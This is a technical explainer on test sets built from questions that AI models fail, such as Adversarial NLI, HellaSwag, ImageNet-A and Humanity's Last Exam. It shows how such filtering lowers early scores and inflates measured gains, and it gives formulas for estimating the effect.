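# Test Sets Built from Questions AI Models Fail: How Filtering Lowers Early Scores and Distorts Measured Gains

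## Test sets made of questions that models got wrong

Researchers measure AI models mostly with test sets, or benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the percentage it gets right. Some test sets contain only questions that earlier models got wrong. The builders write or gather many candidate questions, try them on existing models, discard those the models answer correctly, and publish the rest. Low scores in the test's first months are therefore expected. It is harder to say how low the scores would have been without this filtering, and whether the rise that usually follows means the same thing as a rise on an ordinary test.

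An item is one question and its answer key. The candidate pool is every item the builders considered before dropping any as too easy for models, and the retained set is what they kept and published. The filter model, which many papers call the "adversary model", is the model whose failures determined which items the builders kept. A label error is an item that a model gets wrong only because the official answer is wrong or the wording allows more than one answer.

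The chance floor is the score that random guessing would earn. It is 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, 33% where three labels are equally common, and close to zero where the model has to produce its own answer. A competent model scores above the floor on an ordinary test but may fall below it on a filtered one. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had people write items against a live model until it failed. That same model scores exactly 0% on the test from the first round, 33 points below random guessing. It scores this low because the test contains only items it got wrong, not because it was worse than random at reading.

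### Why builders discard the easy items

Older tests left models little room to improve, and this happened faster each time. By Nie and colleagues' count, models needed about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about seven to pass it on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, needed a harder successor, SuperGLUE, within a year. Bowman and Dahl (2021) report in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that the SuperGLUE organisers asked other researchers for tasks but had to reject the large majority, because BERT, a language model from 2018, already matched or beat a majority vote of human crowdworkers on them. This was also a filter, applied to whole tasks instead of single items. By 2021 models had little room left to improve on the eight tasks that passed it.

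Saturation is still a problem. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest anyone has seen on it. They scored 60 language benchmarks on an index of how tightly the top five models cluster, and 29, or about half, came out high or very high. That share is a rough estimate, because when they changed the settings of the index, the ranking of the benchmarks held up well but fewer than half of them stayed in the same band. Researchers started work on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, until then a standard exam across many subjects.

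Some high scores also came from superficial cues, which are patterns that let a model get the answer without doing the task. The classic case is in natural language inference, where a model reads one sentence and decides whether a second sentence follows from it, contradicts it, or neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowdworkers wrote each second sentence to fit a requested label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that never saw the first sentence. It got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowdworkers often used "no", "never" and "nobody" when asked for a contradiction, and often added a purpose when asked for a neutral sentence, one that might or might not be true. For example, when the first sentence described a woman selling bamboo sticks on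 a loading dock, the neutral sentence said she was doing it to provide for her family.

Gururangan and colleagues then kept only the items their half-blind classifier had missed. The best of three strong models scored 86.5% on the full test but 72.7% on these items. The researchers took the drop as a sign that the models had been relying on the cues. That is likely right, but some of the drop could come from the selection itself, because items that one classifier misses are more likely to be mislabelled or to be hard for other models too. The researchers also noted that filtering can create new cues. Removing every contradiction that contains the word "no", for example, makes the word a cue for the other two labels.

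How long a filter keeps cues out depends on how good the filter model is. SWAG, a test from 2018, asked models to pick which of four endings follows a video caption. Its builders had used simple classifiers to remove wrong endings that were easy to spot, and models at first scored under 60%. Then BERT reached 86%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reported in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% when given only the endings. They built the HellaSwag test to replace SWAG, using BERT as the filter model. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose among answer options without seeing the question, and it scored 87% on HellaSwag. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. These scores put a lower bound on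 how much of each test can be answered without the question, but they do not prove that a model that sees the question takes this shortcut.

### Three ways of building a filtered test

In adversarial filtering, a program selects the test items. It runs a filter model on the candidate questions and drops those that are easy for the model, or keeps the question and replaces wrong options that the model rejects with wrong options that it picks. HellaSwag is the standard example. Bowman and Dahl also use the term for tests that people write to make a model fail, so a reader who sees it in a paper has to check whether a program or a person chose the items.

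In model-in-the-loop writing, a person writes an item, sees at once whether a live model answers it correctly, and tries again if it does. Adversarial NLI was built this way. Builders can repeat the process with a stronger model each time, and Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, see the appeal of a test that changes as models improve. They also warn that writers may focus on a few of one model's weaknesses and include too many rare cases.

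Humanity's Last Exam used expert writing with a model check, a method that suits tests crowdworkers could not write. Specialists sent in questions from their own fields, the organisers put each one to several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers.

Bowman and Dahl object to all test sets built this way. They argue that collecting examples that current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful test. It can remove questions that test skills the task requires but the filter model already has. It also rewards a new model for being different from the filter model, because the new model can rank higher either by making fewer mistakes or by making just as many on the kinds of questions that the filter removed.

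### What happens when the coins are flipped again

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) uses two piles of coins to explain the underlying statistical effect, which isn't specific to AI. The coins in one pile are rigged to always land heads, and the coins in the other are fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand of the fair coins will land heads every time and look rigged. If those fair coins are flipped ten more times, they will land heads about half the time. Their results drop even though the coins haven't changed, because they were selected for lucky first flips and that luck doesn't carry over to later ones.

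Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Cases picked for an extreme, noisy result tend to be less extreme when measured again. Francis Galton described it over a century ago, when he found that the children of tall parents are, on average, shorter than their parents. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of students with extremely high midterm marks, who on average do less well on the final without having become less able.

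Engstrom and colleagues studied why models scored 11.7 points lower on a replica of ImageNet than on the original. The replica's creators had tried to match the two sets by the share of crowdworkers who accepted each image's label. With about ten workers per image, the acceptance rate was 73% for the replica and 71% for the original. With 40 new workers per image, it was 80.7% for the replica and 85.2% for the original. Many of the replica's images had received high acceptance rates the first time by chance. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

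Some test sets are made of questions chosen because a model failed them. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different attempts, so some failures are bad luck. For example, a model might have a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If it tries each question once and only the ones it misses are kept, about 500 will remain. Its score on this retained set is zero by definition on the attempt used for selection. Its rerun score, meaning its score when it attempts the retained set again after selection, will be about 50%. Real candidate pools also contain many questions that the model will fail every time, and the more of those there are, the less the score recovers.

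Most of the failures in Humanity's Last Exam seem to have been persistent. The first models that its builders tested on the finished exam scored between 2.7% and 8.5%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) write in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the low scores are "partially by design", and they attribute the nonzero scores to noise in the models' answers. They add that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

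Luck on repeated attempts explains only part of the effect, because the next model to take the test is usually a different one with different weaknesses. *The Frontier Must Grow* (Schröder, 2026), a small study, shows how much this can matter. Schröder trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict what short computer programs print. The original test held 889 programs that the untrained model had failed in all four of its attempts. Schröder later drew a new test of 2,340 programs without this filter and ran the same models on both. The figures after training are averages over four training runs.

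| Share of programs answered | Exam of earlier failures | Fresh exam |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.3% | 8.3% |
| After round 1 | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| After round 2 | 19.0% | 13.8% |
| After round 3 | 24.6% | 16.7% |

Round 1 looks like the project's great success in the first column, but it did almost nothing for the score on the fresh exam. Schröder explains that the untrained model had only 12 right answers to lose on the selected exam and nearly 900 to gain. Bad luck explains little of that low score, since the model got the same 12 right when it took the exam again. The retrained models made different mistakes, and the selected exam could register almost none of the new ones. Such changes in which questions a model gets wrong are common. When Schröder retrained models on identical data with a different random seed, average accuracy on the fresh exam stayed the same, but each model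 got dozens of programs right that its counterpart got wrong.

The difference between the two columns is a rough estimate of excess gain, which is the gain between two models on the retained set minus their gain on the candidate pool, in percentage points. For round 1 it is about 11 points. The estimate is rough because the fresh exam is only a stand-in for the candidate pool. Its programs came from 78 templates, and the selected exam's came from 25. In the later rounds the two exams agree much better, and most of the gain on the selected exam looks real.

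Ordinary updates to commercial-scale models show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares versions of models from the Llama and Qwen families item by item. Items that the older version mostly failed tended to improve, and items it mostly got right tended to get worse. Regression to the mean does not explain all of this, since the subject areas that got worse differed between the two families. Even so, a filtered test keeps the items that tend to improve and removes most of the others.

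### The climb, and the comparison with people

Any filtered test raises the question of how much of its low first score, and how much of the later gain, comes from the selection. On Humanity's Last Exam, none of the first models scored above 8.5%, but GPT-5 had reached 25.3% by the time the builders' paper came out in January 2026. Medicine has long had the same problem. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* points out that, without an equivalent comparison group, regression to the mean is easily mistaken for the effect of a treatment programme. For a filtered test, the natural comparison group is the full candidate pool, including all the questions the builders rejected.

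*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), in which the research organisation METR proposed rating models by how long their tasks take people, describes benchmarks as "often adversarially selected", meaning that builders favour tasks on which the models of the time do badly compared with people. It gives HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as examples. The paper argues that this selection biases comparisons with human performance. That doesn't settle whether it also distorts measured progress, because a test can misstate the gap between models and people at one moment and still measure the speed of progress correctly.

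Suppose people score 90% on a candidate pool, an older model 60% and a newer one 75%. If a filter lowers both models' scores by 30 points and leaves people's scores unchanged, the newer model ends up 45 points behind people instead of 15. This is the bias that Kwa and colleagues have in mind. The gain from the older model to the newer is still 15 points. If the filter instead lowers the older model's score by 40 points and the newer model's by only 20, the gain becomes 35 points, of which 20 are excess. To show that a measured gain is too large, one therefore has to show that the filter lowered the older model's score more than the newer model's.

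## Finding out how a test set was filtered

Whether a filter lowers one model's score more than another's depends on which models the builders used to filter questions and what those models had to get wrong. An audit therefore starts with the paper's description of how the builders collected their questions. The abstract is often less precise than the methods section, and some important details are in an appendix. "Challenging for current models" may mean that a program replaced wrong answer choices until a classifier failed, that a person rewrote a question until six models failed, or only that one model in four got it wrong.

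### Swapping the wrong answers

Zellers and colleagues describe the adversarial filtering used to build SWAG and HellaSwag. In SWAG, the right ending for each video caption is the caption that came next in the video. A language model wrote many more wrong endings than the test needed, and a program chose among them. The program split the questions at random into two parts and trained several classifiers, called discriminators, on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones. It then tested them on the second part and replaced the wrong endings they spotted easily with others from the surplus. It repeated this process with a new random split each time until the discriminators' accuracy settled. Finally, people removed wrong endings that looked realistic enough to be right.

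One of SWAG's simple discriminators only looked at which words an ending contained. HellaSwag used the same loop with a stronger discriminator, BERT-Large (the bigger version of BERT), and reset and retrained it in every cycle. BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75% on wrong endings from SWAG's own language model, because nearly all the surplus endings were recognisably machine-written. On endings from GPT, an early OpenAI language model, its accuracy fell below 30%, close to the chance level of 25%. The effect of a filter therefore depends on the candidate endings as well as on the filter model.

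The length of the endings also affected how far accuracy fell. For how-to articles from WikiHow, the loop lowered BERT-Large's accuracy to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Zellers and colleagues chose two-sentence endings, which gave people enough text to spot the nonsense while keeping BERT-Large's accuracy low. They then showed crowdworkers six endings at a time, one of them real, and replaced the machine-written ones that the workers found realistic. BERT-Large's accuracy rose during these rounds, so the human check undid a little of the filtering's effect.

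This loop replaces wrong answers and never drops a question for being too easy. The unfiltered version of HellaSwag would therefore have the same questions, with wrong endings drawn at random from the surplus, so anyone who wants to compare the two versions needs the surplus. BERT-Large's first published score came from a new training run on the finished questions, so the selection did not force that score to be zero.

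### Scoring every item for predictability

AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", does drop whole items. Sakaguchi and colleagues first used it on commonsense problems. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) worked out the theory and applied the method to SNLI and other datasets. The reasoning is that if a simple classifier trained on other items can predict an item's label, the item probably contains a superficial cue. The algorithm works as follows.

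1. Train a "warm-up" model on a small random share of the data and set those items aside for good. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part of fixed size and a held-out part. Train a simple classifier on the training part, usually a linear one, and record its predictions for the held-out part. Do this many times with different splits.
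3. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the number of all predictions for it.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per cycle, as long as their scores reach a set threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold to fill a cycle's quota, or when the dataset has shrunk to a minimum size.

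Suppose an item is held out 40 times and the classifiers predict its label correctly 36 times. Its predictability score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it is a candidate for removal. The scores need recomputing in each cycle because a cue loses its predictive value once most of the items that contain it are gone.

Le Bras and colleagues want to find the subset S of the dataset, with at least n items, that minimises R(S), the average accuracy of such classifiers on items they have not trained on. Finding the best subset would mean comparing exponentially many subsets. But R(S) can be written as a sum with one term per item, and each term is that item's predictability score up to a constant. Removing the most predictable items first is therefore a sensible shortcut, although it doesn't guarantee the best subset.

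For SNLI, the warm-up model was RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, trained on 10% of the data. AFLite cut the dataset from 550,000 items to 182,000. Much simpler classifiers made the predictions, but an auditor should count RoBERTa-large as the filter model because those classifiers could use only the information in its representations. The description "filtered with AFLite" is therefore incomplete unless it names the model that produced the representations. Luck affects an item's score less than in a filter with a single attempt, since each score pools many predictions.

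The original SNLI is still public, so anyone can compare models on the full and filtered versions. However, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training items as well as the test items. A model that trains on the filtered data and scores lower has faced harder questions, but it has also learned from a different set of examples, one third the size. Training a model once and scoring it on both test sets would isolate the effect of the test.

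### Deleting every image a classifier could recognise

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from ordinary photographs that image classifiers get wrong. They picked 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, avoiding those that are easy to confuse, and downloaded matching images from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. To filter the images, they ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ten crops of each one. They removed an image if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence.

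The builders then allowed each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat mistaken for a lynx, to appear at most 15 times on their shortlist, and graduate students chose clear images that showed only one of the classes. The finished set has 7,500 images. For dragonflies, the builders started with 81,413 photographs. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80. The students could have chosen hundreds more with more time. The filter removed 89% of the photographs and the later steps removed 99% of the rest, so even here model failure decided only part of the selection.

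Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filters for language data usually remove the easiest items, while theirs also removes those of middling difficulty and keeps only the hardest. Under the 15% rule, ImageNet-A leaves out an image that ResNet-50 gets wrong while giving the right class 30% confidence, even though a slightly better classifier might well get it right. Leaving out such near misses probably makes small improvements harder to see than on a set that required only a wrong answer. A classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same image every time, so luck on repeated attempts doesn't affect the scores, and the two filter models would score zero on any rerun.

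### Writing against a live model

For Adversarial NLI, Nie and colleagues had crowdworkers search for the model's errors. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and was asked to write a sentence that fitted the label but would mislead the model. After each try, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model was wrong, two other people checked whether the sentence fitted its label, and a third broke ties.

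The model that workers had to fool changed between rounds. The first was a single BERT-Large, trained on SNLI and the similar dataset MNLI. For the second round, the builders trained several copies of RoBERTa, adding the first round's examples to the training data, and picked one at random for each turn so that workers could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round used another set of RoBERTa copies, trained on the second round's examples as well, and added passages from news, fiction, speeches and how-to guides. The paper calls these sets "ensembles", a word that usually means several models voting together, but here a sentence only had to fool the copy picked for that turn. A RoBERTa copy can therefore score above zero on its own round's test, which the first round's BERT-Large cannot do.

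Fooling the models became harder after the first round. Workers needed an average of 3.4 tries in the first round and 6.4 in each of the next two. Confirmed errors made up 18% of all examples in the first round, 8% in the second and 9% in the third. The test sets for the three rounds have 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 items, and contain only confirmed errors.

Adversarial NLI's training data, about 163,000 examples in all, includes the sentences that failed to fool the model. Few filtered tests come with so many of their rejected examples. But these sentences can't serve directly as an unfiltered test, because nobody checked their labels and any model trained on Adversarial NLI has already seen them. People also wrote them to trick a model, so they are not a sample of ordinary sentence pairs.

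### Six models and a chance to revise

Humanity's Last Exam filtered questions before they counted as submitted. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports that every question went to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also went to o1-mini and o1-preview, which could not read images. Questions with images, about 14% of the published set, were therefore screened against four models, and the rest against six.

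Under the rule in the article's methods section, exact-match questions, where the model writes its own short answer, had to stump all of the models, and multiple-choice questions had to stump all but one, to allow for a lucky guess. Under the rule in the main text, a multiple-choice question passed if the models on average did worse than random guessing. With five options, guessing earns 20%. If one of six models is right, the average is 17% and the question passes under both rules. If one of four is right, the average is 25% and the question passes only under the methods section's rule. The conflict affects few questions, since only 24% of the exam is multiple-choice and few of those questions can involve an image. The methods section is more specific, so an auditor would record its rule and note the discrepancy.

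The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human reviewers. Some 6,000 of these became candidates for the exam, and 2,500 make up the public set, with others kept in a private set. Question writers could change a question and try it again, and the number of distinct questions behind the 70,000 attempts is unknown. Dividing 13,000 by 70,000 therefore doesn't give the share of questions that the models failed.

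In an earlier version of the same paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, they encouraged question writers to change details such as the number of answer choices. This is a reasonable way to remove lucky successes. But models that failed through bad luck got no second chance, so where luck affected the filter models' results on the retained questions, it mostly lowered their scores.

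*Writing Humanity's Last Exam*, a contributor's account on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, describes trying to write questions that every model would miss. Often several models missed a question but one got it right, which disqualified it. The contributor's son suggested asking for hyperfactorials, which are products of the form 1¹ × 2² × 3³ and so on. They tried different numbers and found some fairly low ones that every model got wrong. The human judges kept the question out of the exam because it was too simple. Still, anyone who tries the same question with enough different numbers will eventually find one that all the models happen to miss, and reviewers cannot always tell from the finished question that its author found it this way.

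GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were all used to filter the questions, and their first published scores come from running them again on the finished exam. GPT-4o graded the answers during filtering, but o3-mini graded them in the published evaluation, so some of the answers that newly counted as correct may have done so because the grader changed.

The exam also changed after its release. The organisers removed questions with major errors, then looked for questions that a model answered correctly with web search but not without it. They checked these by hand and dropped those whose answers were easy to find online. This second filter used other models, including Perplexity's Sonar, and the scores of leading models hardly changed. The organisers put late submissions into a second private set and have announced a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Readers therefore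 need to know the version or date to interpret a score on "Humanity's Last Exam".

### How far models decided the selection elsewhere

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, had a much weaker rule. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports that each question writer saw four answers from OpenAI models and could keep the question if at least one was wrong, but otherwise had to write a new one. A second person then answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if that answer matched the writer's.

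A filter that keeps questions at least one model fails can keep many more than a filter that keeps only questions all the models fail. Suppose each of four models has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly, independently of the others. The first filter has a 34% chance of keeping the question, and the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Real models tend to miss the same questions, which narrows the gap, but SimpleQA can clearly contain many questions that its filter models usually get right.

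Most of the answers came from GPT-4 models with various release dates. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of the four with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let easier questions through. In discussing the results, they say the questions were written to be hard for GPT-4o. But the collection section doesn't list exact versions, so readers can't tell how many questions GPT-4o helped to select.

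*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) later cut the set to 1,000 questions by removing duplicates, balancing topics and reconciling sources. The smaller set still reflects the original filter, because every question in it had already passed the GPT-4 check.

BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, used the stricter kind of rule. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), the question writers confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's research agent Deep Research all failed to answer them. The same paper introduces a smaller, 120-question version, which inherits this filter. *K-BrowseComp* (2026) describes a Korean counterpart that requires questions to be hard to answer through direct search and bars annotators from using language models to write them. That ban covers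 only the writing of questions, so an auditor cannot infer from it whether models helped select them.

GPQA selects questions by people's answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes it as 448 four-option science questions written by experts, which skilled non-experts mostly got wrong even with web access. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most non-experts missed. This rule doesn't use model failures, so it doesn't lower a model's score as it would if that model had been used as a filter. It does distort human scores. Those two experts score 100% on Diamond by construction, so a fair expert score would have to come from new experts.

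Some builders filter whole tasks. BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200. Its builders excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, along with tasks that were too small or too awkward to score, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). After models passed 90% on BIG-Bench Hard, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of the 23 tasks with a harder one to make *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*. They tested each draft on two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini reasoning model, and made the task harder or replaced it until both scored below 70%.

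With 200 questions in almost every task, chance shifts a model's score by only a few points, so it plays a small part in this kind of selection. The builders could still tailor a task to the weaknesses of these two models. In a task about true-or-false expressions, the reference model had no difficulty with longer expressions, which Kazemi and colleagues found it was solving by writing a line of Python. They replaced parts of the expressions with ordinary sentences that a line of code could not evaluate. This was probably partly closing a loophole and partly designing around a particular model's method.

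Many newer tests come with a "hard" subset. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes HealthBench Hard as 1,000 examples from OpenAI's medical test that were especially difficult for the leading models of the time. *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a report on a medical model, adds that no model scored above 32 points when HealthBench Hard was released. These descriptions show that the examples were selected based on model failures, but an auditor also needs the list of models and the cut-off. The full HealthBench is also available, so an auditor can easily compare gains on the two.

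These subsets vary widely among the 2026 test sets. *MedPRMBench* (2026) tests whether models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning. Its hard subset contains 700 of its 6,500 samples, all drawn from medical questions that GPT-4o-mini answered wrongly in all eight attempts. A model with an even chance of being right would fail all eight attempts on about one question in 256, so these failures were mostly persistent. But the filter tested whether GPT-4o-mini could answer the question, while the benchmark tests whether a model can find the faulty step in someone else's answer. Samples also had to meet three other conditions, including that the error be mild and leave the final answer unchanged. Nine leading models scored only 1.5 points lower on the hard subset on average.

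*LingLanMedBench* (2026), a test of traditional Chinese medicine, ranked its items by the results of 14 models and put the hardest 400 from each of 13 tasks into a hard subset. Its difficulty score is D = (1 − μ) + 0.5σ, where μ is the models' average score on the item and σ measures how much their scores differ. The paper calls σ the variance, but σ usually means the standard deviation, its square root. If answers are simply right or wrong, the choice changes the ranking. An item that no model solves gets D = 1 either way. An item that one of the 14 solves gets 0.96 with the variance but 1.06 with the standard deviation, which would put it ahead of the unsolved item in the selection for the hard subset. An auditor would need the code to find out which version the builders used.

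*DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning over rules, made its hard set by automated filtering followed by rounds of human validation. It held out part of the validated hard items for testing and returned the rest to the training pool. Researchers could use the returned items to check whether a result on the hard set holds for similar items, since both groups passed the same filter, but they would need rejected items to find out what the filter did.

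The table compares all of these tests. A dash marks a point that the descriptions above leave open.

| Test | Filter models | What an item needed to stay | Revision or replacement | Where rejected items survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | Several simple classifiers | Wrong endings that the classifiers did not spot easily | Automatic, of wrong endings | – |
| HellaSwag | BERT-Large, retrained each cycle | Same, plus agreement among crowdworkers | Automatic, of wrong endings | – |
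| SNLI after AFLite | Linear classifiers using RoBERTa-large | Low predictability across many random splits | None | Original SNLI |
| ImageNet-A | Two ResNet-50s | Both wrong on all ten crops, with at most 15% confidence in the right class | None | – |
| Adversarial NLI | BERT-Large, then two sets of RoBERTa copies | The one model in use wrong, label confirmed by people | Up to 5 tries, later 10 | Training data, unchecked |
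| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1; for text also o1-mini, o1-preview | All wrong; for multiple choice, all but one | Authors could revise and retry | – |
| GPQA Diamond | None in the rule | Both experts right, most non-experts wrong | – | Full GPQA |
| SimpleQA | Four GPT-4 models, later three and GPT-3.5 | At least one of four answers wrong | Writer had to start a new question | – |
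| SimpleQA Verified | Those of SimpleQA, inherited | Passed checks on duplicates, topics and sources | – | SimpleQA |
| BrowseComp | ChatGPT with and without browsing, early Deep Research | All failed | – | – |
| K-BrowseComp | – | Hard to answer through direct search | – | – |
| HealthBench Hard | Leading models of the time | Especially difficult for them | – | Full HealthBench |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Best reported model on each task | Whole task: best model not above average human rater | None | BIG-Bench |
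| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Gemini 1.5 Flash, experimental Gemini reasoning model | Whole task: both below 70% | Builders made tasks harder and retested | – |
| MedPRMBench, hard subset | GPT-4o-mini | Wrong eight times out of eight, plus three other conditions | None | Full test |
| DeonticBench, hard set | – | Automated filter, then human validation | – | – |
| LingLanMedBench-Hard | 14 models | Among the 400 highest difficulty scores in its task | None | Full test |

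### What an auditor should write down

Six facts about a test are worth recording before looking at any trend in its scores.

- Which models did the filtering, in which exact versions and with which tools. A family name such as "GPT-4" is not enough to tell whether a later score belongs to a filter model. The record should include any automatic grader, and for a derived test it should go back to the parent's filter.
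- How many attempts each model made at each item. A single miss may be bad luck, while eight misses in a row rarely are. For Humanity's Last Exam, the 70,000 logged attempts are a total for the whole project and don't reveal how often each model tried each question.
- Whether one model had to fail or all of them, and whether the rule applied to single items or to whole tasks. If the models took turns, as in the later rounds of Adversarial NLI, the relevant number is how many faced each item.
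- Whether authors could revise an item after a model got it right, and how many times. If a paper gives the number of attempts but not the number of distinct questions, the pass rate says little about how difficult the original questions were.
- Whether the published starting score is a rerun score or simply reuses the answers from the selection. If the first scores come from models outside the filter, as ImageNet-A's do, they show how far the difficulty carries over to other models, which is a different quantity.
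- Whether the rejected items survive, and in what condition. The most useful case is a hard subset published together with its full test, because anyone can then run two models on both and compare the gains. Where the rejects are unpublished, the builders may still have them, and even a random sample of a few hundred with checked answers would give a rough estimate of excess gain.

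## Calculating what filtering does to a starting score and to later gains

An auditor who knows the filter rule and roughly how reliably each model answers each question can calculate how the filter changes a score. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with an invented pool of 1,000 questions.

The filter model, M, always solves 500 of these items, solves another 200 half the time, and never solves the other 300. On an average run it gets 500 + 100 = 600 right, so it scores 60%. The builders run M once and keep the items it misses. This removes all 500 items that M always solves and about 100 of the 200 that it solves half the time. The other 100 stay, along with the 300 that M never solves, so the retained set has 400 items. When M tries this set again, it solves about half of the 100 and none of the 300, so it scores about 50 out of 400, or 12.5%.

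If a chart starts from the 0% that M scored on the selection attempt, the first 12.5 points of later improvement don't require a new model, because M would gain them by retaking the test. All the gains below therefore start from the rerun score.

### From the example to the formulas

For any item, let p be the probability that M solves it on one attempt, let q be the same probability for a later model, N, and let a be the probability that the filter keeps the item. Let E[ ] stand for an average over the candidate pool. The two models' expected scores on the pool are then μ = E[p] and ν = E[q].

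N's expected number of right answers on the retained set is the sum of q × a over all items, and the expected size of the set is the sum of a. N's score is therefore E[qa] / E[a]. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it is positive when both tend to be high on the same items. So E[qa] equals ν × E[a] + Cov(q, a), and dividing by E[a] gives

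N's score on the retained set = ν + Cov(q, a) / E[a].

Strictly, this is a ratio of two expected values rather than the expected value of a ratio, but with hundreds of items the difference is negligible. The formula holds for any filter. N's score stays at ν if the filter selects items regardless of difficulty, because the covariance with q is then zero, and falls below ν if the filter favours items that are hard for N.

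If M gets one attempt and the builders keep its failures, then a = 1 − p. The average of a is 1 − μ, and Cov(q, a) is −Cov(p, q). This gives

N's score = ν − Cov(p, q) / (1 − μ).

M's rerun score comes from putting M in N's place. The covariance of p with itself is its variance, Var(p), which measures how much M's success rate differs from item to item:

M's rerun score = μ − Var(p) / (1 − μ).

The gain on the retained set is the difference between these two scores. Subtracting the gain on the pool, ν − μ, leaves

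excess gain = (Var(p) − Cov(p, q)) / (1 − μ).

In the example, the average of p² is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.55, so Var(p) = 0.55 − 0.6² = 0.19. Dividing by 1 − μ = 0.4 gives 0.475. Subtracting this from μ = 0.6 gives 0.125, which matches the 12.5% found by counting.

A builder can predict a filter's effect before applying it by estimating Var(p) and Cov(p, q) from runs over the pool. Two runs of M are enough to estimate Var(p), even though p can't be observed directly. If attempts are independent, M gets an item right twice with probability p², so Var(p) is the share of items M gets right both times minus μ². In the example, M would get 550 items right twice, which again gives 0.55 − 0.36 = 0.19. One run of each model is enough to estimate Cov(p, q), which is the share of items both models get right minus μν.

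Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, derives these estimates and warns that with only a few attempts per item, luck adds to the differences between items' observed success rates, which makes their variance too high. Wang subtracts the part due to luck. In a comparison of two models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, with five attempts per problem, omitting this correction produced an error of about 70% in the variance of the difference between the models.

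The formulas assume that attempts at the same item are independent of each other. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) makes the same assumption to predict how often language models succeed over repeated samples. The assumption fails if the builders reuse a cached answer. The formulas also assume that p stays the same between the selection and the rerun, so an unannounced model update or a new grader would invalidate the calculation. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) makes the equivalent point about students, whose scores can regress only if they have a stable ability to return to.

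### How low the filter model starts

Wang splits the variance of a model's single-attempt results into two parts. Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions and is Var(p). Prediction variance comes from a model's giving different answers to the same question. For right-or-wrong scoring the two add up to μ(1 − μ). If ρ is the share due to differences between questions, the rerun formula becomes

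M's rerun score = μ × (1 − ρ).

A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same image has ρ = 1 and a rerun score of zero. A model with the same chance of answering every item correctly has ρ = 0, and filtering doesn't change its score. In the example, ρ is 0.19 / 0.24, or 0.79.

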